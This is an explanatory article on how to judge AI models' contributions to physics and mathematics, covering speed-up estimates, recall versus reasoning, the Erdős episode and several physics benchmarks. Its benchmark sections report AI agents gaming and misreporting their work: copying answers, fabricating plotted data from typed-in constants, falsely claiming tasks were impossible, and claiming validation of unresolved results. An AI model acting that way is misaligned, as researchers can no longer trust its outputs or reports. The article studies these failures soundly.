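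Getting the results right took about one of the two weeks. If everything else had taken no time, the speed-up in the first row would have risen to between 13 and 22. For a much larger speed-up, Schwartz would have needed output with fewer errors or a quicker way of finding them. Formal proof could help a lot here, at least for theorems. A mathematician who trusts Lean only has to check the statement and its definitions, which may take days even if the proof would take months to read.

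The speed-up is much smaller when the model is compared with an expert who already knows the answer. If Lupsasca's own calculation took three eight-hour days, his half-hour session with the model gives a speed-up of about 50. But a physicist who knew about Weyl's coordinates might need only an hour, which would reduce the speed-up to about 2.

Comparing a model that uses algebra software with a physicist who doesn't would give the model credit for what the software did. On 4gravitons, von Hippel writes that most of the gluon paper's authors seem to prefer pen and paper and wouldn't necessarily know how to simplify such formulas in Mathematica. He expects that the model did the algebra by writing code for SymPy, a free algebra package.

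A large speed-up on one step may also make little difference to a whole project. Before the Hermite episode, Gowers had asked GPT-5 about a stricter version of his condition. It gave him a proof in 22 seconds, which he estimates saved him one to three hours. One of his research students then pointed out that the condition was too strict to be useful. Even if the proof had been useful, saving two hours on a 100-hour project would give S = 100/98, or about 1.02.

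### Recall and search

A correct answer can pass all of these checks even if the model remembered it or looked it up instead of working it out. Bubeck's test in the GPT-5 report is a good example of how to guard against this.

The test concerned gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly moving downhill. The size of each move is the slope multiplied by a number η, called the step size. For a bowl-shaped function whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, mathematicians have long known that the method works for any η below 2/L. A recent paper examined when the improvement at each step is never larger than the one before. Its first version proved that this always holds for η up to 1/L and can fail above 1.75/L. The second version proved that it also always holds from 1/L up to 1.75/L.

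Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the condition without adding assumptions. After 17 minutes and 35 seconds, the model produced a proof for η up to 1.5/L, which Bubeck checked and found correct. If D_k is the improvement at step k, and Δ is the change in slope between the two points that step connects, the proof uses standard inequalities to show that

D_k − D_{k+1} ≥ (3/(2L) − η) |Δ|².

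The right-hand side cannot be negative as long as η is at most 3/(2L), which is 1.5/L.

Bubeck calls this about half-way to the second version, though it closes two-thirds of the gap. He estimates that some experts could have done it in hours and most would have needed a few days. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and as far as he knew nobody had asked the question before. He checked the model's reasoning for web searches and compared its proof with the published one.

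The incomplete answer is good evidence against copying, because a model that had found the second version would presumably have answered 1.75/L. Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models later derived 1.75/L from the question alone, but he doesn't describe any controls for those runs. Another author, Nikita Zhivotovskiy, reran his queries in a temporary session so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. This precaution is easy to take, and it is important for researchers who have already discussed their unpublished work with the same chatbot.

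The same report includes a "cautionary tale" about two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had been curious for years about clique-avoiding codes. Given n people, the problem is to find how many lists of pairs are needed so that every group of two or more people contains an odd number of the pairs on at least one list.

For three people, one list with all three pairs is enough, since each pair counts as one and the whole group counts as three. For four people, you need two lists, because a single list would have to include all six pairs, and the group of four would then contain an even number of them.

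GPT-5 first gave the answer as about n, and invented a post on a question-and-answer site to support this. When the researchers challenged it, it gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 (rounded down) lists are needed. The researchers then showed that this many is enough, and thought they had solved the problem. But the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was identical to his. After the researchers learned of his paper, they made a fresh query to GPT-5 Pro, which found it.

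Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without recognising where it came from. Checking the proof line by line, or even in Lean, would have confirmed that it was correct but not revealed that it was already known. A literature search has to be a separate step, and it makes sense to do it in a new conversation, with a prompt that asks for earlier work rather than a solution.

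### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

The best-known confusion of this kind happened in October 2025. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website that lists the hundreds of problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that the site listed as open, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil then wrote on X that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

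Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

Some of the criticism was also misleading. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck and colleagues say the prompts told GPT-5 to search the internet for a solution, and it returned references. The mistake was Weil's description of the result.

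GPT-5's search was impressive. For one problem, it found the solution in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and a published review of that paper had overlooked it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that the mathematicians could check it. For another problem, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and added the short step that connected it to Erdős's problem. So search and reasoning aren't always clearly separate, though finding an existing solution is still a different achievement from inventing one.

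AI tools have since helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, Scientific American reported in 2026. Most of that help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. According to Physics World, prompting a language model directly was enough to solve problem 1196. Bloom and others also began posting unsuccessful literature searches on the site. These make it less likely that the next announced solution will turn out to be decades old, though they can't prove that a problem is open.

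### The attempts nobody reports

The mathematician Terence Tao calls the silence about failed attempts one of the biggest biases in judging how often these tools succeed. The earlier example of twenty physicists follows a general rule: in n independent attempts, each with a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven set up a database of attempts on Erdős problems around the time of GPT-5.2. It gives a rough idea of how often a single attempt succeeds. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports success rates of one to two per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 78 per cent. Bloom's site listed 685 open problems at the end of October 2025. At the same rate, one attempt at each would give about ten solutions on average, so a company could announce ten real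 successes with a model that failed in more than 98 per cent of its attempts.

Newer models do much better, but the same calculation applies to problems now at the limit of their ability. Real attempts also aren't independent, because some problems are much easier than others. The Decoder reports that Tao suggests models working alone have mostly solved obscure problems with fairly simple solutions. If so, running the model more times on hard problems would help less than the formula implies.

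Good checks matter more when success rates are low. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and 15 of its answers are correct. A check that accepts all the correct answers and rejects 98 per cent of the 985 wrong ones would still let through about 20 wrong answers, so more than half of the reported successes would be false.

The number of attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but failed attempts still take time. If a successful attempt with AI is ten times faster than working alone, but only one attempt in five succeeds and failures take as long as successes, the overall speed-up is 2. Physicists working without AI also abandon projects, and estimates of T_alone usually leave out that time, which makes the speed-up look smaller than it is.

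### Who has a stake in the result

The GPT-5 report has 14 authors, seven of whom worked for OpenAI, including Bubeck and Lupsasca. Lupsasca and Weil also co-wrote the gluon and graviton papers. Anthropic published both of Schwartz's essays and paid von Hippel for his article.

Von Hippel explained the arrangement on 4 gravitons. He asked for payment because he is a freelance writer without a salary, and charged about the middle of his usual range for journalism. Anthropic could suggest only light edits. He avoided signing anything, even a confidentiality agreement, so that he could tell his readers if the company put pressure on him, which he says it didn't.

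Rival companies also have interests, and OpenAI and Anthropic each described GPT-5.2's work in physics in a way that is defensible but suits the company. OpenAI's headline was that the model had derived a new result in theoretical physics. Anthropic (2026) described the model's contribution as pattern recognition, which it called useful but different from the conceptual leap of knowing where to look.

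A company's financial interest may affect which successes it publicises, how it describes them, and which comparison it uses for the time saved, but it can't make a wrong symmetry satisfy an equation. Outside critics have found gaps in this kind of reporting. In Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles*, the computer scientist Prithviraj Ammanabrolu said that the GPT-5 report was more a series of case studies than a scientific paper. It didn't give enough detail to repeat the experiments or compare different approaches.

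There are also good reasons to take the claims seriously. Lupsasca published a link to his conversation, OpenAI released the first graviton transcript, and Anthropic put some of Claude's working files online, so others can check for exaggeration. The physicists have reputations to lose. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbid this because a model can't take responsibility, so he accepted full responsibility for the paper in its acknowledgments. The Erdős claim was discredited within days because the person who knew the problems best could check it. Since then, researchers outside the companies have tested models on whole papers and unpublished problems, which gives more reliable evidence than any collection of successes.

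### What a report should disclose

Von Hippel doesn't expect physicists to meet the standards of a paper on AI. He would have liked at least the level of detail in his own last research paper, which included samples of what went into the AI system and what came out. Besides the prompts, output and cost that he asked about in March, readers need:

- Any files or hints the model received, the exact model and harness, and whether the model could search the web or use earlier conversations.
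- The number of problems and attempts, including those the researchers abandoned, and how they chose which to report.
- The checks, who did them, and which parts of the result nobody has checked.
- The search for earlier solutions, with its date.
- The hours people spent on prompting and on checking, listed separately, along with the model's running time.
- The basis for the estimate of T_alone, including who would do the work, what software they would have, and whether they would already know the answer.
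- Any payment, employment or free access from the company that made the model, and any right it had to edit the account.

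## Tests in which agents must reproduce whole papers

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and marks the answers in the same way. Failures count as much as successes, which removes much of the doubt about unreported attempts. Some physics benchmarks, such as CritPt and TheoPhysEval, pose short unpublished problems. Others start from a whole paper or research project, and models do much worse on most of these than you would expect from the success stories.

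### Astrophysics papers with the answers blanked out

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) splits 20 peer-reviewed astrophysics papers into 111 tasks, most of them written by one of the original paper's authors. Astrophysics suits this kind of test because most of the work happens on a computer and much of the data is public.

The easiest tasks would take an expert a few minutes. One is to count the stars in a satellite catalogue that have a well-measured distance and a measured speed and lie within a certain range of the Sun (the answer is 864,268). The hardest would take several weeks. One is to write a program that calculates the gravitational forces in a simulated universe, and to show that its typical error is about one part in 100,000.

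The agent received the data and the text of the paper, with the results removed. It had up to six hours and five million tokens. A task counted as a success only if every number was within a tolerance set by the paper's authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 22 per cent, and GPT-5 averaged 18 per cent. Sonnet's score rose to 39 per cent when only the best of its repeated attempts at each task counted, so it could do many of these tasks but not reliably.

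Ye and colleagues also checked for contamination. When they took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess every answer, no model got more than about 8 per cent right. When they left the results in the papers, some agents copied them and scored 15 to 20 per cent higher, or more, often after several failed attempts at the calculation.

Agents also gave up early. Sonnet 4.5 typically used about 30,000 tokens, less than one per cent of its allowance, and o4-mini typically stopped after two minutes. Agents often said, wrongly, that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible.

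### PRBench and its zero

For PRBench, more than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics nominated papers whose results depend on numerical work. Qiu and colleagues count 11 subfields among the 30 papers, though their table lists 13. An expert first reproduced each paper, and a second expert checked the reproduction. The benchmark excludes papers that omit essential steps or need more than a few hours of computing, so a competent physicist can reproduce the remaining papers from the text.

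The agent gets the paper and a list of the data files to produce. A second agent then compares its work with the expert's and gives four scores, which combine as

S = 0.05 S_method + 0.30 S_code + 0.60 S_data + 0.05 S_complete.

GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex scored 78 per cent for understanding the method, 43 per cent for implementing it correctly, 21 per cent for matching the numbers and 92 per cent for delivering everything requested. Together these give its overall score of 34 per cent. The other four models, all in OpenCode, scored between 18 and 21 per cent overall.

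Qiu and colleagues count a run as an end-to-end success only if all four scores are above 90 per cent. They tested six combinations of model and harness, three times on each paper, and no run succeeded. The rule is strict enough that an agent scoring 85 per cent for the data and 100 per cent for everything else would fail, despite an overall score of 91 per cent. But the agents were far below even that level, with a best average data score of 21 per cent.

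Thirty papers is also a small sample. If an agent could reproduce 3 per cent of papers like these, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of reproducing none in a random set of 30. If it could reproduce 10 per cent, the chance would be about 4 per cent. The zero result therefore suggests that success was rare for these agents, but not that it was impossible.

### One task, step by step

One PRBench task uses the density matrix renormalisation group, or DMRG, a method for finding the lowest-energy state of a chain of quantum particles. If each particle has two possible states, an exact description of 50 particles takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a million billion. DMRG keeps only the most important part of this description:

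1. Solve a short chain exactly and divide it into a left and a right half.
2. Calculate how much each state of one half contributes to the solution. These weights add up to 1.
3. Keep the states with the largest weights. If the weights are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, keeping two states loses only 1 per cent.
4. Add particles in the middle and repeat until the chain is long enough. This is the warm-up.
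5. Move the dividing line back and forth along the full chain, choosing the states again at each position, until the energy stops changing.

The last step, called sweeping, is needed because the warm-up chooses its states for chains that are shorter than the final one.

Agents often described the method correctly. One of them wrote a program with all the expected parts, but its sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. Its plotting scripts drew exponential curves from decay constants the agent had typed in, not from the simulation's results. The files had the right format, but the numbers in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

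In other attempts, agents gave up on DMRG and tried to solve the whole chain exactly. This works for a few particles, but the memory it needs grows very quickly. For 15 two-state particles, the full matrix has 2³⁰ entries and takes up 8.6 gigabytes, and no PRBench environment has more than 8. Agents also built huge matrices to measure simple properties of the chain, though a better-organised calculation doesn't need them.

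Agents made similar mistakes in other tasks. In one, a missing factor of i, the square root of −1, turned an array of results into "not a number". In another, an agent left out a standard reordering step, which shifted a laser pulse to 500 femtoseconds before time zero and left almost nothing in the window the agent was supposed to plot. An agent working on nuclear structure replaced a demanding set of equations with a simpler one. It got the total energies and sizes of the nuclei roughly right, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, well outside the tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

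The agent made one mistake by reading an older paper's notation in a modern way. The paper, on quarks, used k for the strength of the force that holds quarks together. The agent read k as κ, a parameter in modern programs for the same kind of calculation, and so mixed two incompatible conventions.

Most of these programs ran without an error message, and Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced a strange result back to its cause. The instructions banned made-up data, but the agents seemed to lose track of such rules during long runs. Schwartz's Claude did much the same when it adjusted parameters to make plots match, but Schwartz was supervising it and noticed.

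### Why good partial scores can go with few successes

Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. On average it gets 19 steps right, so marking step by step gives it 95 per cent. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the agent gets each step right 85 per cent of the time, its chance of reproducing the whole paper falls to about 4 per cent. To succeed in half of its attempts, it would need to get each step right 96.6 per cent of the time. A small improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden jump in the number of finished papers.

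The score that matters depends on how the agent is used. A physicist who checks every step can benefit a lot from an agent that gets 19 out of 20 right, but someone who only wants the final number can't.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed *PRL-Bench* to limit this effect. They took 100 papers published in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, between August 2025 and March 2026, and turned each into a research task with several parts. The parts were mostly independent, so an early mistake didn't ruin everything after it. Models were given the background and the goal but not the paper or the method. They could run code but not search the web, and GPT-5 marked their answers and intermediate steps.

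Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 44 out of 100, followed by Qwen 3.5 Plus with 40. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all scored between 34 and 38. The scores include partial credit and are averaged over five runs. The parts are mostly independent, so errors carried from one part to the next can't alone explain the low scores. For most of the models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong formula or concept, but 64 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers.

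The printed sample task raises some doubt about the marking. The task is to simulate particles on a grid with specified approximations, and the reference answers have up to 16 decimal places. The printed instructions for the marking model require strictness but include no numerical tolerance. A correct simulation with slightly different technical choices could therefore lose marks.

### Changing the conditions of a known result

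*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different group led by another Zhang, reports both kinds of score. It contains 63 Reproduce problems, in which models must derive a published result, and 43 Discover problems, in which they must work out what follows from a change to a published theory. Models had neither the source paper nor any tools for the Reproduce problems, so they had to rederive the results. They answered the Discover problems twice, once without tools and once with them. For four of the five models, the tools included running code and looking up papers. Most problems have four or five parts.

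The table gives the percentage of problems for which every part was right.

| Model | Reproduce | Discover, without tools | Discover, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65 | 56 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54 | 33 | 30 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52 | 19 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49 | 23 | 37 |

These results let us check the assumption that errors are independent. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88 per cent of the Reproduce parts right, and a problem has 4.4 parts on average. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 58 per cent of the problems completely, but it solved 68 per cent. For Kimi K2.6, the same calculation gives 37 per cent, and the actual figure was 49 per cent. Errors therefore tend to occur in the same problems, so the simple formula underestimates the share of complete solutions a little.

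One answer by DeepSeek v4 Pro shows how this happens. In a problem about the rapid expansion of the early universe, it had to find the coefficient of cq in the expansion of F(T + cC + qQ + cqM). If F(x) were x², the coefficient would be 2TM + 2CQ, but DeepSeek's method would have given only 2TM. This omission made three of the four parts wrong, but it reduced the model's count of complete solutions by only one.

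Much of the Reproduce score could come from models recalling published results. Going by the dates in the source list, 26 of the 63 problems come from seven papers on string theory and related subjects published between 1997 and 2002. Some of these are among the most cited papers in theoretical physics, and the models' training data probably includes many textbooks and lecture notes that cover their results. By contrast, 37 of the 43 Discover problems start from papers released in July or August 2026.

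Changing the conditions makes recall less useful, and sometimes harmful. One Discover problem concerns the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors. Each eigenvalue has a projector, another matrix that picks out the part of a vector belonging to it. Take the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1 + ε). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1 + ε, and its projectors are

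P₁ = rows (1, −1/ε) and (0, 0)

P₂ = rows (0, 1/ε) and (0, 1).

As ε goes to zero, the eigenvalues merge and both projectors grow without limit, but their sum stays finite because it is always the 2×2 identity matrix. This is standard when two eigenvalues merge with each other and no others.

In the Discover problem, two such pairs merge at the same point. Each pair's sum then also grows without limit, and only the sum over all four projectors stays finite. A model that applies the familiar rule to each pair therefore gets the wrong answer. Without tools, DeepSeek v4 Pro solved all five parts of this problem and Qwen3.7-Max solved two. Adding an r³ term to Lupsasca's equation would be a similar test.

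Without tools, four of the five models did worse on Discover than on Reproduce. The drop may partly reflect reliance on recall, but the two sets also cover different subjects, and the Discover problems have slightly more parts. The fifth model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better on Discover, which suggests it doesn't depend on having seen the result. However, its answers came through a chat interface at a higher reasoning setting than the others, which may have helped. A cleaner test would give each model both the original and altered versions of the same problem.

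Tools mostly helped with calculation. Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of answers to the same problems, with and without tools. Calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 when models had tools, while conceptual errors rose from 70 to 75. Software can expand an expression correctly, but the model still has to identify when a rule no longer applies.

### FrontierPhysics: a research brief instead of a paper

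In November 2026, You, Ke and colleagues argued in *FrontierPhysics* that reproducing a paper is a poor test of research because the paper reveals the question and most of the route to the answer. They had 42 physicists turn their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects took more than 8,000 hours in total, or about 140 hours per task. For each task, the agent gets any data it needs and a brief like one a supervisor might write at the start of a project. It has up to ten hours to do the research and write a paper.

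In one task, a laser shines on a chain of strontium atoms. At a certain laser setting, the chain changes from a disordered state to an ordered one, and the agent has to find that setting for a long chain. It can take measurements only on a simulated device with at most three atoms, so it has to use those measurements to build a model of longer chains.

In short chains the change is gradual. Physicists therefore measure the order in chains of different lengths L, multiply it by a factor that depends on L, and look for the point where the curves cross. The usual factor is L^(1/8), but a chain with free ends needs sin(π/(L + 2))^(−1/8). From 7 to 11 atoms, the first factor grows by 5.8 per cent and the second by 4.6 per cent, which moves the crossing point. A paper on the subject would state the right factor, but the agent has to find or derive it. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts at this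 task. It also used more measurements than is realistic and didn't calibrate the device.

The brief tells the agent which transition to look for and how to measure the order. So FrontierPhysics mainly leaves out the method, and the agent doesn't have to come up with a worthwhile research question.

The marking has two stages. A program checks the agent's numbers against reference values, and a reviewer agent reads the paper, code and records of the run. The physicist who wrote the task lists some requirements as blockers, and failing any of them means failing the task. Runs that pass get a quality score from the remaining criteria:

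score = 100 × Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the importance of a criterion, from 1 to 10, and sᵢ is 0, 1 or 2. For example, marks of 2, 1 and 0 on criteria with weights 8, 5 and 2 give 100 × 21/30 = 70. But if one number is wrong, the score is zero, however good the paper is.

You and colleagues tested 22 models, with three attempts at each task. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Attempts with correct numbers | Attempts that passed | Tasks passed at least once |
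|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8 | 27.4 | 44.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest setting) | 39.3 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5 | 8.3 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (highest setting) | 19.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |

The difference between the top two is too small to tell which is better. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 77 of its 168 attempts, but 31 of those 77 failed a blocker. A test that checked only the numbers would have made Opus 5.5 look much closer to doing publishable research.

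Tasks also differed a lot in difficulty. If Opus 5.5 had the same 27.4 per cent chance of passing every task, it would pass about 62 per cent of tasks at least once in three attempts, and about one task all three times. Instead, it passed 45 per cent at least once and eight tasks all three times. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if every task were equally difficult. An attempt cost about $27 on average, or nearly $100 per pass, excluding the cost of checking which attempts passed.

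### What the failures had in common

Physicists read all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting. They attributed nine of the failures to the tests or the reviewer agent, and correcting these raised the pass rate from 15 to 20 per cent. Among the 143 attempts originally marked as failures, they found a lack of rigour in 48 per cent, poor physical intuition in 34 per cent, weak use of the literature in 27 per cent and failure to follow instructions in 26 per cent. Some attempts could have more than one problem.

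A typical lapse in rigour was to check a result using the same wrong assumption that produced it. In a cosmology task, the agent's program had to measure a characteristic distance between galaxies, left over from sound waves in the early universe. The program reported a precise distance even for data that contained no trace of it, and a test on such data would have revealed the problem. In a task about polymers, the agent kept a wrong sign and adjusted other parameters to compensate. It then claimed to have validated the result, although its appendix described the unresolved problem.

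The FrontierPhysics paper concludes that a lack of physics knowledge is not the main weakness. PRL-Bench seems to show the opposite, since wrong formulas and concepts caused about half of most models' errors. Differences between the tests could explain this. PRL-Bench used older models and turned off web search, so the models had to remember the right formula, while agents in FrontierPhysics are expected to search the literature. In PRL-Bench, a model also had to give each error one of four labels, none of which covered a bad check or poor judgement.

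The FrontierPhysics reviewer is also a model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Claude Opus 5.5 re-marked an earlier round of attempts, it passed 26 of GPT-6 Astra's, close to the 25 that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed. But it passed 44 of its own attempts, of which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed only 37. The physicists' own papers and manuscripts scored 96 per cent on average on the applicable criteria, which suggests that the standards are reasonable, although three of them failed a blocker. Nobody has reported how many of the tasks a human expert could pass in ten hours.

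### Real collider data

In a 2026 proof of concept, agents ran particle-physics analyses on open data from three detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The detectors ALEPH and DELPHI recorded electron-positron collisions until 2000, and the third, CMS, records collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. These analyses test skills that a derivation doesn't, such as separating rare events from similar-looking ones and estimating what the detector missed.

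Such an analysis can be checked against a published measurement. But an agent can also aim for the published number, and in PRBench agents sometimes worked backwards from the expected output. A few demonstrations can't show how often this happens. You et al. list a newer test, Collider-Bench, in which agents must reproduce many particle-physics analyses.

### How quickly the scores go out of date

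ReplicationBench tested models from 2025, and PRBench and PRL-Bench tested models from early 2026. Newer models have overtaken all of these. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of ReplicationBench with late-2026 models, so its 22 per cent figure is mainly useful as a record of how agents performed in 2025.

FrontierPhysics ran older and newer models on the same tasks, which gives some idea of how fast agents are improving. The pass rate rose from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and from 9.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 27 per cent for Opus 5.5. Given these gains, a current agent would probably reproduce at least some of the PRBench papers.

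Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, found a similar pattern across the sciences when it updated its AstaBench test in spring. GPT-5.5 improved on several individual skills, especially writing and running code and analysing data. Recent gains were largest in the hardest workflows, where costs also rose most. Carrying out a whole research project remained the hardest category.

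## Tests on short unpublished problems, and errors in the answer keys

GPT-6 Astra passed fewer than a quarter of its attempts at the FrontierPhysics tasks, but it solved 49 of the 50 shorter problems that *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave to five agents. A typical *TheoPhysEval* problem takes a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields much longer. A few weeks earlier, results on CritPt, the best-known test of this kind, had suggested that strong models got about two-thirds of research-level problems wrong. Most of that difference seems to come from the tests and the way they are run and marked, not from the models.

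### Where the problems came from

Chandra and colleagues asked experts for problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. They wanted the hardest problems the experts could think of, but they didn't reject a problem just because an agent could solve it.

These conditions exclude most of the interesting results, because an expert who has solved something important will want to publish it. Some contributors sent an unpublished calculation from their notes. More often, they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. The answers are new, and a few might be publishable, but the methods are known.

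The 50 problems are spread unevenly over 11 areas, from fluid flow and bacteria to string theory. Quantum field theory has seven problems and particle physics has two. The organisers mostly invited people they knew, and this kind of problem is easier to produce in some fields than in others.

### Numbers instead of formulas

Physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and a program that compares formulas may not recognise two versions as equal. Chandra and colleagues therefore had the agents put specific numbers into their formulas and marked only the resulting number. They could have used another model as the judge, but it would have made errors of its own.

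One problem asks how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of light particle, turn into photons inside a solid. The original answer was a formula. The version for agents gives values for quantities such as the interaction strength and the refractive index, and asks for the rate at two axion masses, 25 and 15 electronvolts. The solid absorbs energy only in amounts of 16.6 electronvolts, so the rate for the lighter axion is presumably zero. An agent with a slightly wrong formula would probably get at least one of the two rates wrong.

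A numerical answer still depends on conventions. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, and changed the marking to allow for the choices the agents had made.

Each agent attempted every problem in two tracks, "realistic" and "isolated". It could run code in both, but it could search the web only in the realistic track. Most problems had an eight-hour time limit.

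### The Page time of a black string

One problem is about the entropy of black hole radiation, which measures how strongly the radiation is entangled with the black hole. This entropy grows at first, but if black holes don't destroy information, it must eventually stop growing. The moment it stops is called the Page time, after the physicist Don Page.

The problem is to find the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched out along a line, in a four-dimensional spacetime with negative curvature. Two branes, surfaces at which space ends, meet at a line called the defect. In this kind of model, the entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest suitable surface, and there are two candidates. One runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays constant. The other runs from the defect through the black hole to a second defect on the far side, and its area grows with time. The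 Page time is when the growing area equals the constant one.

The prompt is only two sentences long. It mentions the two kinds of surface but doesn't explain why they matter. A solver would need to:

1. Find a paper that Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, had written with colleagues about the same situation in five dimensions.
2. Adapt its equations to four dimensions. Let u be the distance from the defect, with the horizon at u = 1, and let μ(u) be the angle of the surface between the branes. For each unit of length along the string, the area of the first surface is then

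 A = ∫ √(1/h + u²μ′²) / (u sin μ)² du, with h = 1 − u².

In five dimensions, the denominator is (u sin μ)³ and h = 1 − u³. The third step is to find the smallest-area surface numerically. The integrand is infinite at the defect, so the program has to start slightly away from it, where μ ≈ π/2 + cu² for some unknown number c. The program tries a value of c, follows the surface outwards, and adjusts c until the surface meets the brane at a right angle. The fourth step is to calculate how the second area grows and find when the two areas are equal. Both are infinite at the defect, so only their difference matters.

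Raju needed about a day to do this, even though he could start from his own earlier calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other people with the right background would have needed several days. GPT-6 Astra solved it for $1.78 with web access and $1.10 without. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved it both times.

The other three agents, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek, failed both with and without web access. The web gave Gemini and GLM a better starting point, but they used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to the number of dimensions in the problem. Without web access, all three calculated lengths instead of areas. A length has only one factor of u sin μ in the denominator, so they used the power 1 or 3 where the problem needs 2.

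### Scores and costs

The table gives the number of problems solved and the average cost of an attempt.

| Agent | Solved with web | Solved without web | Cost with web | Cost without web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 | $2.33 | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $4.81 | $5.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $1.90 | $1.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | $0.75 | $0.72 |
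| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $6.23 | $7.43 |

GLM's costs are at list prices. Chandra and colleagues had a subscription and actually paid about $1.80 per attempt.

Each agent ran only once on each track, so luck could have affected the scores. Suppose that Astra has the same chance p of solving any problem of this type. The lowest plausible value of p is the one at which a score of 49 or better would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

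p⁵⁰ + 50p⁴⁹(1 − p) = 0.025.

This gives p ≈ 0.894. The same reasoning gives 0.999 for the upper end, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 99.9 per cent. For a score of 46, it runs from 81 to 98 per cent. "Near-perfect" fairly describes Astra's result, but the result is also barely compatible with a true rate of 90 per cent.

The results don't show that Astra is better than Opus 5.5 either. With web access, they differed on only three problems, and Astra solved all three. If they were equally good, all three differences would favour the same agent one time in four. One of Opus's three extra failures came from repeatedly reaching its output limit, and it solved that problem on the other track. In another, it used the starting conditions from a paper it had found instead of those in the prompt. It made no such mistake without the web.

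### The unsolved problem, and the experts' mistakes

No agent solved a problem that showed a curve and asked for the differential equation behind it. The equation could have no derivative above the first, at most five terms, and round coefficients between −1000 and 1000. The contributor's answer was

f′(t) = D^(1/5)f(t) − 5D^(1/3)f(t) + 500f(t − 1) + 550.

D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, which lie between leaving a function alone and differentiating it once. They depend on all the values of f since time zero. The term f(t − 1) is the value of f one unit of time earlier, and f is −1.1 before time zero. The last two terms therefore cancel until t = 1 (500 × (−1.1) + 550 = 0), and then suddenly start to affect the solution.

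Few readers would expect all this from the words "differential equation", and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may seem unfair. Other equations might also fit the curve, so they would have accepted any that matched it well by eye. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the numbers. It's hard to learn much about an agent from this failure. Without this problem, Astra would have scored 49 out of 49.

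Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. They don't say how many problems this affected. The experts had often written the paper behind the problem and still made mistakes, so other answer keys probably contain errors too.

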